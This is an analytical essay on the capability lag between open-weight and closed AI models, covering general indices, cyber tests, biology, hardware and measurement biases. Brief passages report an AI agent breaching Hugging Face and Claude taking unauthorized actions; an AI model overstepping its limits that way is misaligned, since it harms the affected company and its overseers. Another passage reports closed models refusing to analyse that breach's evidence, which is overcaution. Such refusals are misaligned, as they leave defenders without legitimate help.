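The average lag over all days is longer than the lag on release days because the lag grows between open-weight records. If the frontier rises smoothly, and open-weight records come R days apart and are each L days behind on release, the lag climbs from L to L + R and averages L + R/2. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on release. If the next open-weight record came 90 days later, the lag would reach 154 days just before that release and average 109 days over the whole period. Reports of a two-month lag on release day,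 a three-and-a-half-month average and a five-month lag on the last day could therefore all be correct.

The release-day figure is fairer for comparing developers, or successive models from one developer. By that measure, Moonshot's lag fell from 95 days with Kimi K3 to 64 with K3.1 Pro. The current figure of 93 days is better for showing how old the best downloadable capability is. It also gives a lower bound on the lag at the next level up. If closed models passed that level 93 days ago and no open-weight model has reached it yet, the lag there will be more than 93 days.

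## How the lag has changed from 2023 to 2026

In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In December 2026, Raschka put the lag at three months. Open-weight models narrowed the gap considerably in 2024. Since then, measurements of the lag have risen and fallen without a clear trend, and analysts disagree mostly because they choose different tests, starting dates and models.

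### Llama 3.1 405B, 16 months or 71 days behind

The one-year estimate came from a study of hundreds of models released since 2018. TIME reported that Epoch AI's researchers compared scores on technical benchmarks and also looked at the computing power used in training. The lag varied by benchmark. Epoch AI later said it ranged from six months on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to 20 months on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects.

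The leading open-weight model at the time was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released on July 23, 2024. TIME gives its lag as 16 months, and Raschka gives it as 71 days. Both figures are right because they count from different closed models. TIME counts from OpenAI's release of the first version of GPT-4, which Llama had by then matched. Raschka counts from the first closed model that scored as high as Llama, and 71 days before Llama's release was May 13, 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o.

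At least two other analyses give different answers. The 2025 essay *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses the WeirdML benchmark and also counts from GPT-4, but from the June 2023 version, because earlier versions could not take in enough text for the test. Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis instead treats Llama as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, because their ECI scores of 128 and 130 were too close to separate.

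| Closed model used for comparison | Release date | Llama's lag on release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 14, 2023 | 497 days |
| GPT-4, June version | June 13, 2023 | 406 days |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 71 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, counted as a tie | June 20, 2024 | None |

Which row to use depends on the capability. If GPT-4 could already do something dangerous, the world had 16 months to prepare before Llama could do it too, but only ten weeks if the task needed a model as good as GPT-4o.

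The answers are so far apart because no model surpassed GPT-4 for so long. It led the ECI for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, while the typical leader since then has lasted about seven weeks. SemiAnalysis explains that OpenAI built GPT-4's immediate successors to be cheaper and faster, not smarter. During a plateau like this, a tiny difference in score can greatly change the lag. An open-weight model that scored just below GPT-4 in July 2024 would have been 16 months behind. One that scored just above it would have been compared with Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, and been less than five months behind. When leaders last seven weeks, the same difference in score usually changes the lag by only a few weeks.

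Still, the lag did fall in 2024. DeepSeek-V2 became the first open-weight model to match GPT-4 on the ECI in May 2024, about 14 months after GPT-4's release. Eleven weeks later, Llama matched a closed model that was only ten weeks old. The frontier had barely advanced for a year, and open-weight developers had closed most of the gap in that time.

### Estimates since 2024

TIME's article suggested that Meta's next model, Llama 4, might narrow the gap further, but DeepSeek narrowed it first. In late 2024, the best downloadable model on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, was Microsoft's Phi-4, which scored 29 percentage points below OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was 2 points below the best closed model when Epoch AI updated its comparison that February. Llama 4 Maverick disappointed when it came out in April. It scored 133.5 in the October 2025 version of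 the ECI, below the 136.2 of a DeepSeek-V3 update released less than two weeks before it.

Most later estimates use either Epoch AI's index or scores from Artificial Analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (Yaroslav Bulatov, writing as yaroslavvb, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index to calculate a release-day lag for each open-weight model that beat all earlier open-weight models. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fits a trend to the same index and then to 18 benchmarks. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) also starts from the Intelligence Index. Nathan Lambert, who helps build open models at the research institute Ai2, thinks the index somewhat overrates open-weight models, so his estimate of a six-month lag is partly a judgement.

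| Published | Source | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | TIME, on Epoch AI's report | Several benchmarks | About 12 |
| August 2025 | *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* | WeirdML | More than 11, at the level of OpenAI's first reasoning models |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, average over score levels since January 2023 | 3.5 |
| February 2026 | Lambert | Judgement, starting from the Intelligence Index | About 6 |
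| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, average over days since January 2026 | 4, or 6 by the strict comparison |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index, on release day | 9.8 for DeepSeek-V3, 2.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 3.4 for GLM-5.2 |
| June 2026 | Dborin | Average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 |
| August 2026 | SemiAnalysis | Time to match the first closed model of a new kind | 8.5 for reasoning models, 4.8 for agents |
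| September 2026 | Mozilla | METR's task lengths | 4.4 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index, on release day | 2.3 for Llama 3.1 405B, 4.3 for DeepSeek-R1, 3.1 for Kimi K3, 2.1 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 5.7 for Amazon's Ergo |

The rows measure different things, so the last column does not show how the lag changed over time. The October 2025 average goes back to January 2023 and includes the long wait for an open-weight model to match GPT-4. It is still short because open-weight models caught up much faster at most other levels on the scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro already had a higher score than Ergo when Ergo came out, so Ergo's lag is not that of the best open-weight model.

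### Is the lag shrinking?

SemiAnalysis makes the boldest claim, that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before. It divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), each with its own benchmarks. At the start of an era, one laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, which others then work out and copy. SemiAnalysis measures how long open-weight models take to match the first closed model of the era.

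In the first era, Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-3.5 Turbo almost 17 months after OpenAI began selling access to it in March 2023. In the second, an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The lag roughly halved each time, but there are only three figures, and two depend on debatable choices.

SemiAnalysis starts the agent era with Claude Opus 4.5 because experts regard it as the first reliable agent. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out within three weeks and did better on SemiAnalysis's tests, and open-weight models took six months to match it. The second figure depends on the benchmarks used. On SemiAnalysis's reasoning tests, the original R1 scored 12 points below o1, so SemiAnalysis counted o1 as matched only when the updated R1 came out in May 2025. On the ECI, the original R1 had already passed o1-preview,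 which came out 130 days before it. With that lag as the second figure, the three lags are 17, 4.3 and 4.8 months, so the lag fell sharply and then barely changed.

The series by yaroslavvb appears to show a steadier decline, from almost 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026. The December 2024 figure, its highest, comes from DeepSeek-V3, which is level on the Intelligence Index with Claude 3 Opus, then 9.8 months old. V3 ranks much higher on other scores. SemiAnalysis puts it within 1.5 points of GPT-4o, which was 7.5 months old. In the October 2025 ECI, V3 scores above both GPT-4o and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024. The first closed models to score higher than V3 were o1-preview and o1-mini, released 3.5 months before it.

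The Intelligence Index is unreliable for this period because it uses hard tests from 2026, on which older models score so low that their ranking is partly luck. It ranks Solar Mini, a small model, above stronger models of its time, such as Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2-70B, and yaroslavvb had to exclude Solar Mini. A similar error in ranking V3 could account for much of the decline.

Dborin extended the falling line until it reached zero on December 3, 2026, the date in the title, when an open-weight model would match the frontier. Raschka published his comparison on that same day, and the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. He used a different index from the same firm, but the prediction still missed by about three months.

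Dborin had not taken the prediction seriously either. On the 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but it had grown somewhat on most of the other tests. A composite index that gives coding a lot of weight would show a shrinking lag even if the average across skills had not changed.

### Is it growing?

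The case for a growing lag usually starts from DeepSeek-R1. On the September 2026 version of the ECI, R1 scored just below o1, which OpenAI had released 34 days earlier. No later open-weight model on the index has clearly come so close. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* tentatively concludes from WeirdML alone that the gap was not shrinking, but not that it was growing. R1 did not match OpenAI's first reasoning models on that benchmark, and neither did any open-weight model released in the next seven months, including the update to R1 and new models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

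DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024, and R1 25 days later, on January 20, 2025. V3 was a conventional model. DeepSeek built R1 from V3 by training it to reason at length, which was what had put OpenAI ahead. The lag appears to shrink if the trend line starts at V3, the high point of the series that shows a decline, and to grow if it starts at R1, the low point in the series that show growth.

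Starting later avoids the problem. The next table lists six open-weight models from the May 2026 version of the ECI, each with a higher score than the one before, and shows how many days earlier a closed model had reached the same score.

| Open-weight model | Release date | ECI | Closed model already at that level | Lag on release, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 28, 2025 | 142.2 | o1 | 162 |
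| Qwen3-235B (July version) | July 25, 2025 | 145.8 | o3 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 1, 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 229 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 27, 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 173 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 7, 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5 | 243 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 20, 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 |

The average lag is just under six months. The evidence in these six lags that the lag is growing depends on two models, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3. A straight line through all six rises by about six days a month, but it rises by only three days a month without GLM-5.1 and is flat without both models. GLM-5.1 has the longest lag in the table only because it fell a tenth of a point short of GPT-5's score, which Kimi K2.6 passed 13 days later.

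Revisions to the index can affect the measured lag as much as new models do. In the May scores, Qwen3 passed 145 points 100 days after o3. In the September scores, the first open-weight model to pass 145 was Kimi K2 Thinking, 204 days after o3. An analyst comparing 2025 with earlier years at that threshold could therefore find a short or a long lag, depending on when they downloaded the data.

Late test results can also change the estimated lag. When Epoch AI published its October 2025 estimate, the updated R1 was the best open-weight model with an ECI score. Epoch AI warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was because several newer models had too few test results. Qwen3, which had been available since July, later received a higher score than R1. Using Qwen3 instead cuts the strict lag on the day of publication from 317 days to 197.

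Epoch AI's own estimates also rose, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as "widening slightly". But the method changed between the two estimates, and the first was too imprecise to establish that the gap widened, since its 90% interval easily includes four months. The score gap rose from 7 points to 8, but the interval around the 7 ran from 0 to 14.

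### How constant is "roughly constant"?

Lambert observes that every four to six months, a new open-weight model prompts claims that open models are closer to the frontier than ever. He thinks they are just keeping pace. The claims are understandable because people write about a record-breaking open model on the day it comes out, when the lag is always shortest.

Raschka's figures fit his view. Without Ergo, the lags on release are 71, 130, 95 and 64 days. The first, from July 2024, is a week longer than the last, from November 2026. Lambert's forecast has been less accurate. In February 2026 he expected open-weight models to remain six to nine months behind, but most general estimates since then have been shorter. He would probably answer that the indices don't measure what closed models do best.

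In a later essay, *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objects to treating the gap as one number, because the skills people care about, and so the tests they run, change every 12 to 18 months. Soon after ChatGPT's release, the focus was on conversation, mathematics and simple code. By 2026 it had moved to complex programming and other work by agents. A lag of four months in both 2024 and 2026 may therefore describe two different abilities, and followers needed different methods to catch up in each. Followers need new training exercises to teach a model to reason or operate a computer, and they may not get them as quickly next time.

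With that reservation, the lag can be called roughly constant from mid-2024 to the end of 2026, though it varied a good deal. Averages across many days or benchmarks lie between about three and a half and six months. Most individual releases were two to eight months behind, but a few estimates fall outside that range, such as 34 days for R1 and 9.8 months for V3. For some skills, the lag is at the upper end of the range for averages or just above it, as in cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The lag was longer before mid-2024, when open-weight models took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level.

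There is less evidence for a constant lag than the number of estimates suggests. Only 23 of the 324 open-weight models that yaroslavvb tracked were the best open-weight models when they came out, and those 23 are spread over about three years. Epoch AI's average for early 2026 covers 148 days, but only a handful of models held the open-weight lead in that time, so the daily figures are far from independent. Lambert, Dborin and yaroslavvb all use the same index, so their disagreement is more about interpretation than data. Nearly all the record-setting models since R1 come from a few Chinese companies, so several months of the series would look different if one of them had stopped publishing its weights.

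With so few releases, a slow trend could easily go unnoticed. If the lag had grown by a tenth of a month every month since July 2024, it would have gained about 2.7 months by November 2026. The lags of two releases in the same month can differ by more than that, as those of GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 did. A much faster trend is harder to reconcile with the figures. Growth of a quarter of a month every month would have added almost seven months since July 2024, which is more than the general estimates from 2026 allow.

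A trend too slow to detect would also make little difference to planning. The forward-looking lag is b / (1 − g), where b is the current lag and g is its growth per month. A current lag of four months therefore implies a wait of 4.4 months if the lag is growing by a tenth of a month each month, and 3.6 months if it is shrinking at that rate. Ignoring the trend would cause an error of less than two weeks in either case, whereas choosing between Epoch AI's two criteria for a match changes the answer by two months.

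## Lags for particular capabilities

An open-weight model can be close to the frontier in one skill and far behind in another, and a general score averages over these differences. Someone worried about computer attacks or biological weapons needs to know the lag in the relevant skill. Cybersecurity is the best skill to examine, because at least four groups measured its lag in 2026.

### Short cyber tasks and a simulated network

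In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the cyber lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for older closed models that had done about as well.

One test had 70 short tasks, each requiring a specific skill. AISI grades them by the experience a person would usually need to solve them: 18 suit someone technical with little knowledge of security, 25 need one to three years' experience, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels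 of difficulty. Both of those models were released in February, so GLM-5.2 was four months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A model has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model even at release. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months.

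AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many of them and only a few networks. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the security skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. If planning was the problem, it would also hold GLM-5.2 back on long projects outside security, and fixing that weakness would shorten several lags at once.

In similar internal tests, AISI had found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind. The cyber lag thus seems to have shrunk by two or three months while the general lag hardly changed. The true cyber lag in 2026 may be slightly shorter still, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models.

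### Is the cyber lag longer than the general one?

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2 in the same month. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. This agrees with AISI's results on short tasks. It rates the model's overall capabilities as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, in December 2025. By CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than it was overall.

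By Epoch AI's estimates, however, open-weight models lag further behind in cybersecurity than in general capabilities. Its Cyber ECI is a version of the ECI built from security benchmarks. In October 2026, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, led the open-weight models with 160 points. It scored above GPT-5.4 from March (157) and below two closed models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165). Barry and a colleague therefore put the cyber lag at six to seven months. In May, Epoch AI had estimated the general lag at four months.

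Most of that difference comes from the method. The cyber figure is based on ranking GLM-5.3 behind GPT-5.5 because of a two-point gap, and a similarly strict comparison gives a general lag of six months. The cyber lag is also measured from mid-October, although Z.ai had published scores for GLM-5.3 by mid-August, when the lag was about two months shorter. Epoch AI also warns that some of the cyber scores come from only a few tests. Together, the CAISI and Epoch AI results give no good reason to think that the cyber lag is consistently longer or shorter than the general one.

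A fourth estimate, from the safety research firm Lyptus Research, applies METR's measure of task length to cybersecurity. Ten security professionals helped establish how long 291 tasks take a person. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* puts open-weight models 5.7 months behind closed ones. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 452*, names the open-weight model as Z.ai's GLM-5. Task length at the frontier has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best closed models can manage tasks about twice as long as GLM-5 can. Those closed models had reached tasks of roughly three hours, which would put GLM-5 at about an hour and a half.

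These task lengths depend heavily on how much computing the testers allow. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3-Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million, the model's task length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress, which is longer than the lag. Open-weight models may not gain as much from a higher limit, but if they do, someone who allows them more tokens than the testers did could match the results recorded for closed models much sooner than the lag would lead one to expect.

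Differences in set-up also make it unsafe to compare a closed model from one study with an open-weight model from another. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) used the same method in June 2025, with a single attempt at each task, and found a task length of six minutes for the best models. Going from six minutes to three hours takes almost five doublings, or about two years at the rate either study found, but the models in the Lyptus study came out only eight months later. Much of the rise must come from the change of tests.

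Even within cybersecurity, the lag depends on the skill. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known weaknesses in software. That beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But GLM-5.3 scored below both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a weakness into a working attack.

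### How soon open-weight models matched the jumps of April 2026

AISI warned that its estimate of four to seven months does not show how long open-weight developers would need to match a much larger advance. The estimate is based on how long GLM-5.2 took to match models from February 2026 and earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since AISI began testing. Both were well above the trend AISI had estimated in February, a doubling every 4.7 months in the length of cyber tasks that frontier models complete 80% of the time.

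Within weeks, the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, and its average results clearly did not match those of the April models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi reached step 17 of the 32-step network on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. On ExploitBench, Kimi did not achieve the most serious outcome in any of 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it in 20 on average.

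But Kimi did complete the whole network once in its ten runs, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. Whether Kimi had caught up depends on how the model will be used. A company choosing a model for routine security work needs one that succeeds reliably, and Kimi was still behind for that purpose. An attacker who can make ten attempts may need only one success. The lag to a first success will often be shorter than the lag to equal reliability, and most published estimates are closer to measuring the second.

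In September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argued in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 has strong cyber abilities of the kind that Mythos Preview had first shown five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the paper does not claim that the two models perform equally. A few weeks later, GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index.

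In December, AISI published a follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which describes three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, did about as well on them as Claude Mythos 5, which AISI takes to represent the closed frontier of June 2026. This implies a lag of about five months. If the June frontier was at least as high as the April one, open-weight models also matched the April jumps within about seven months. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held", so the unusually large jump in capability did not take unusually long to match. The evidence is limited to one open-weight model on three networks, and neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network.

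### Science, software, furniture and biology

GLM-5.2's scores on CAISI's tests show how unevenly a single open-weight model can perform. The table gives its percentage scores on some of these tests, along with those of three closed models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
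| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Science olympiad problems (FrontierScience) | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Fixing problems in public code (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Security puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

The difference in mathematics has disappeared, but only because all four models answer nearly every question correctly. GLM-5.2 is much further behind on PortBench, a private software test that CAISI wrote. CAISI found it significantly weaker there than Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed its coding between the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

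Epoch AI tested visual and spatial reasoning about furniture assembly, using 60 photographs of three IKEA builds. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about seven months behind. If the scores rose steadily, that lag corresponds to about 36 percentage points.

Results for long projects are mixed. GLM-5.3 came second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software engineering projects, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. But when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its employees' work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined ones. The security firm Irregular ran 13 long attack scenarios in simulation, and GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available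 model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). None of these three tests gives a lag in months. The lag was nearly seven months on AISI's simulated network and 4.4 months in Mozilla's analysis of METR's software tasks.

The lag in biology is harder to estimate, although Amodei singled out biology in July when he warned about open-weight models. AISI tested only cybersecurity and says that its results don't support conclusions about other capabilities. CAISI recorded how often and in how much detail GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions, but not whether its answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models, which shows that its safeguards are weaker but doesn't measure its ability in biology. Its high score on GPQA Diamond, which includes biology, is better evidence of that ability,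 though answering multiple-choice questions is very different from guiding someone through laboratory work.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is an estimate by the safety group SaferAI that GLM-5.2 is a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. That estimate is too vague to compare with the cyber estimates. Using the cyber lag for biology would assume that developers catch up equally fast in both, which GLM-5.2's scores in the table give reason to doubt.

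### From a data centre to a home computer

GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. CAISI used a compressed version that stores each parameter in one byte, so the weights take up about 750 gigabytes. The largest consumer graphics cards of 2025 had 32 gigabytes of memory, so running the model would take at least 24 of them.

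People with more money can more easily run a strong open-weight model in private. Saxe points out in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that eight H200s, a type of data-centre chip, are enough to run GLM-5.2 this way. Together, the eight chips have about 1,100 gigabytes of memory. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that someone with one ordinary graphics card is limited to running a small open-weight model locally, and that such a model is typically much weaker than the best closed models.

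This adds a second delay, between an open-weight model reaching some level and a model small enough for a home computer reaching it. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models that run on consumer graphics cards catch up with closed models in a year or less. That estimate counts from the closed model's appearance, so it includes the first delay. The second delay is therefore at most six months if open-weight models of any size take six months to catch up, or eight if they take four.

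If Epoch AI's estimate holds for cybersecurity, models that run on a home computer would match the abilities of Opus 4.6 by about February 2027 and those of Mythos Preview by about April. Both dates are rough, because the estimate concerns general performance and was made before open-weight models could do much long work as agents. Small models may take longer to learn to attack a network than to answer exam questions.

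Renting removes much of the second delay. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on cloud servers. A user can also pay a company that already hosts the model, at low prices. At the developers' advertised rates, a full run on AISI's simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Short tasks that DeepSeek and Opus 4.5 both always solved cost 28 cents each with DeepSeek and $12.50 with Opus 4.5. The second delay therefore matters mainly for people who can't rent, or who don't want any company to have a record of what they do.

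### The lag for the people one fears

The argument about speeding up the frontier needs a capability and a group of people. Let c be the capability, τ its own lag, and h the further delay before the group in question can run the open-weight model. Then

date of access = T_frontier(c) + τ + h

Suppose closed models would gain some ability in January 2028, open-weight models would match it six months later, and it would take another six months for a model with that ability to run on a consumer graphics card. A criminal group with a server would get the ability in July 2028, and an individual with one card would get it in January 2029. If closed models gained the ability three months earlier and neither delay changed, both would get it three months earlier. The argument still holds for each, although the delay is six months for the criminal group and a year for the individual.

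A speed-up matters only if it is in a capability that people fear. A laboratory that gets better at mathematics three months sooner has not necessarily brought forward anything in biology. But skills are hard to separate. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 to write software, and KrASIA quotes the company describing it as a model for "frontier coding with emergent cyber capabilities". If cyber skill is partly a by-product of programming skill, developers racing to build models that program better will also bring forward cyber capabilities, even if they don't intend to.

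For some people, the open-weight lag is only an upper limit on how long they wait for a capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of the costs and benefits of open release, separates the lag between release dates from the time a sophisticated actor needs to find an adequate substitute by any route. A government that can train its own model, steal one or get round the safeguards on a closed one does not have to wait for an open-weight release. Some attackers, by contrast, gain access only with the open-weight release, because they avoid closed models in case the developer is watching. Saxe argues that this fear held many of them back until GLM-5.2 gave them a capable agent they could run in private.

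A defender's lag depends on which models it is willing and able to use. By Raschka's figures, an organisation that will use only American open-weight models was about six months behind the frontier in December 2026, while an attacker willing to use Chinese ones was three months behind. Access to closed models does not always help. When an OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, closed models refused to analyse the evidence because their safeguards treated the work as dangerous. Hugging Face used its own copy of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. The open-weight lag therefore applied to that job, even though better closed models were already on sale.

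## What makes the measured lag too short or too long

Every lag reported so far depends on test scores and release dates, and both can be misleading. The resulting errors can make open-weight models look closer to the frontier or further behind it than they are. The errors that make them look closer seem to be larger, though the size of most errors is unknown.

### Public and private tests

Anyone can download the questions of a public benchmark, but not those of a private one. A developer can therefore raise its model's score on a public benchmark without making the model much better at anything else, either by writing training exercises that closely resemble the questions or by failing to remove the questions from its training data. Closed developers can do this too, so it shortens the measured lag only if open-weight developers do it more. Epoch AI considers that plausible and gives it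 as one reason its four-month estimate may be too low.

In CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the measured lag depended heavily on who had chosen the tests. On the tests DeepSeek reported, the model was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI is an American government body and might be suspected of favouring American models, but it committed to its list of tests in advance and did not select them by their results.

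V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's school mathematics tests and on FrontierScience. But it scored 44% to Opus's 60% on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, and 46% to 63% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outsiders may have seen. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro also trailed by 14 percentage points on CTF Archive Diamond, whose security puzzles are public. It may be weaker at long tasks that require a model to act as an agent.

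The same pattern appears across a wider range of tests. An analysis of 17 benchmarks from spring 2026 measured how long open-weight models took to reach about 110 score levels. They were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The analysis counted a benchmark as private if the public couldn't access its data. The private ones were METR's task lengths, WeirdML, two sets of ARC-AGI puzzles, FrontierMath and its hardest tier, the reasoning test SimpleBench, and FictionLiveBench, which tests how well models follow long stories. The public ones included GPQA Diamond, MMLU and several math and programming tests.

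Some material from the private group of tests has reached the developers of closed models. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath material, and testing a closed model on ARC-AGI means sending the puzzles to its developer's servers. If this helped a closed model reach some score early, the measured lag at that score is too long. WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's tests do not have this problem, and a single evaluator runs each of them on all the models. The public group has a different weakness, because many of the scores on its older tests come from the models' own developers.

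The public and private benchmarks also test different skills. Lags were longest in reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so the effect of secrecy can't be separated from the effect of the skill. Training towards public tests therefore probably explains only part of the four-month difference. Such training can also affect the private figure, because a developer can train for the kind of task a private test contains without seeing the questions.

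### Closed models that the public cannot use

Most estimates start counting when a closed model goes on sale. If the developer had the model earlier, the lag behind the best model in existence is longer:

lag behind the true frontier = lag behind the released frontier + time the closed model was held back

Counting from a model's publication date instead of its release date can add months to the measured lag. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o3 as published on December 20, 2024, and released on April 16, 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 was 217 days behind o3 by the publication date and 100 days behind by the release date. Using the longer figure means assuming that the December version was already as good as the one released in April.

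The measured lag can be too short when a company holds a model back before selling it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic revealed the model in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues explain that it went to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune that Anthropic first sold a model of that class to the general public on June 9. Raschka counts the lag of Amazon's Ergo from that later model, Claude Fable 5. If Mythos Preview had already reached Ergo's score in April, Ergo was between seven and eight months behind when it was released, instead of just under six.

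Holding back one model matters less when a rival sells something similar. In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In CAISI's tests, the two were almost level on PortBench, which tests rewriting software, and GPT-5.5 did better on CTF Archive Diamond. But Mythos Preview led by 57% to 41% on ExploitBench, which tests building working attacks, the skill that had worried Anthropic. The released frontier was therefore close to the true one in rewriting software but well short of it in building attacks.

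Later in 2026, several leading developers were holding models back at once. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal Anthropic model that staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though smaller than the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to the same article. By September, both companies were giving some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Outsiders can't calculate how much these delays add to the lag, because the companies don't routinely publish when they finish their models.

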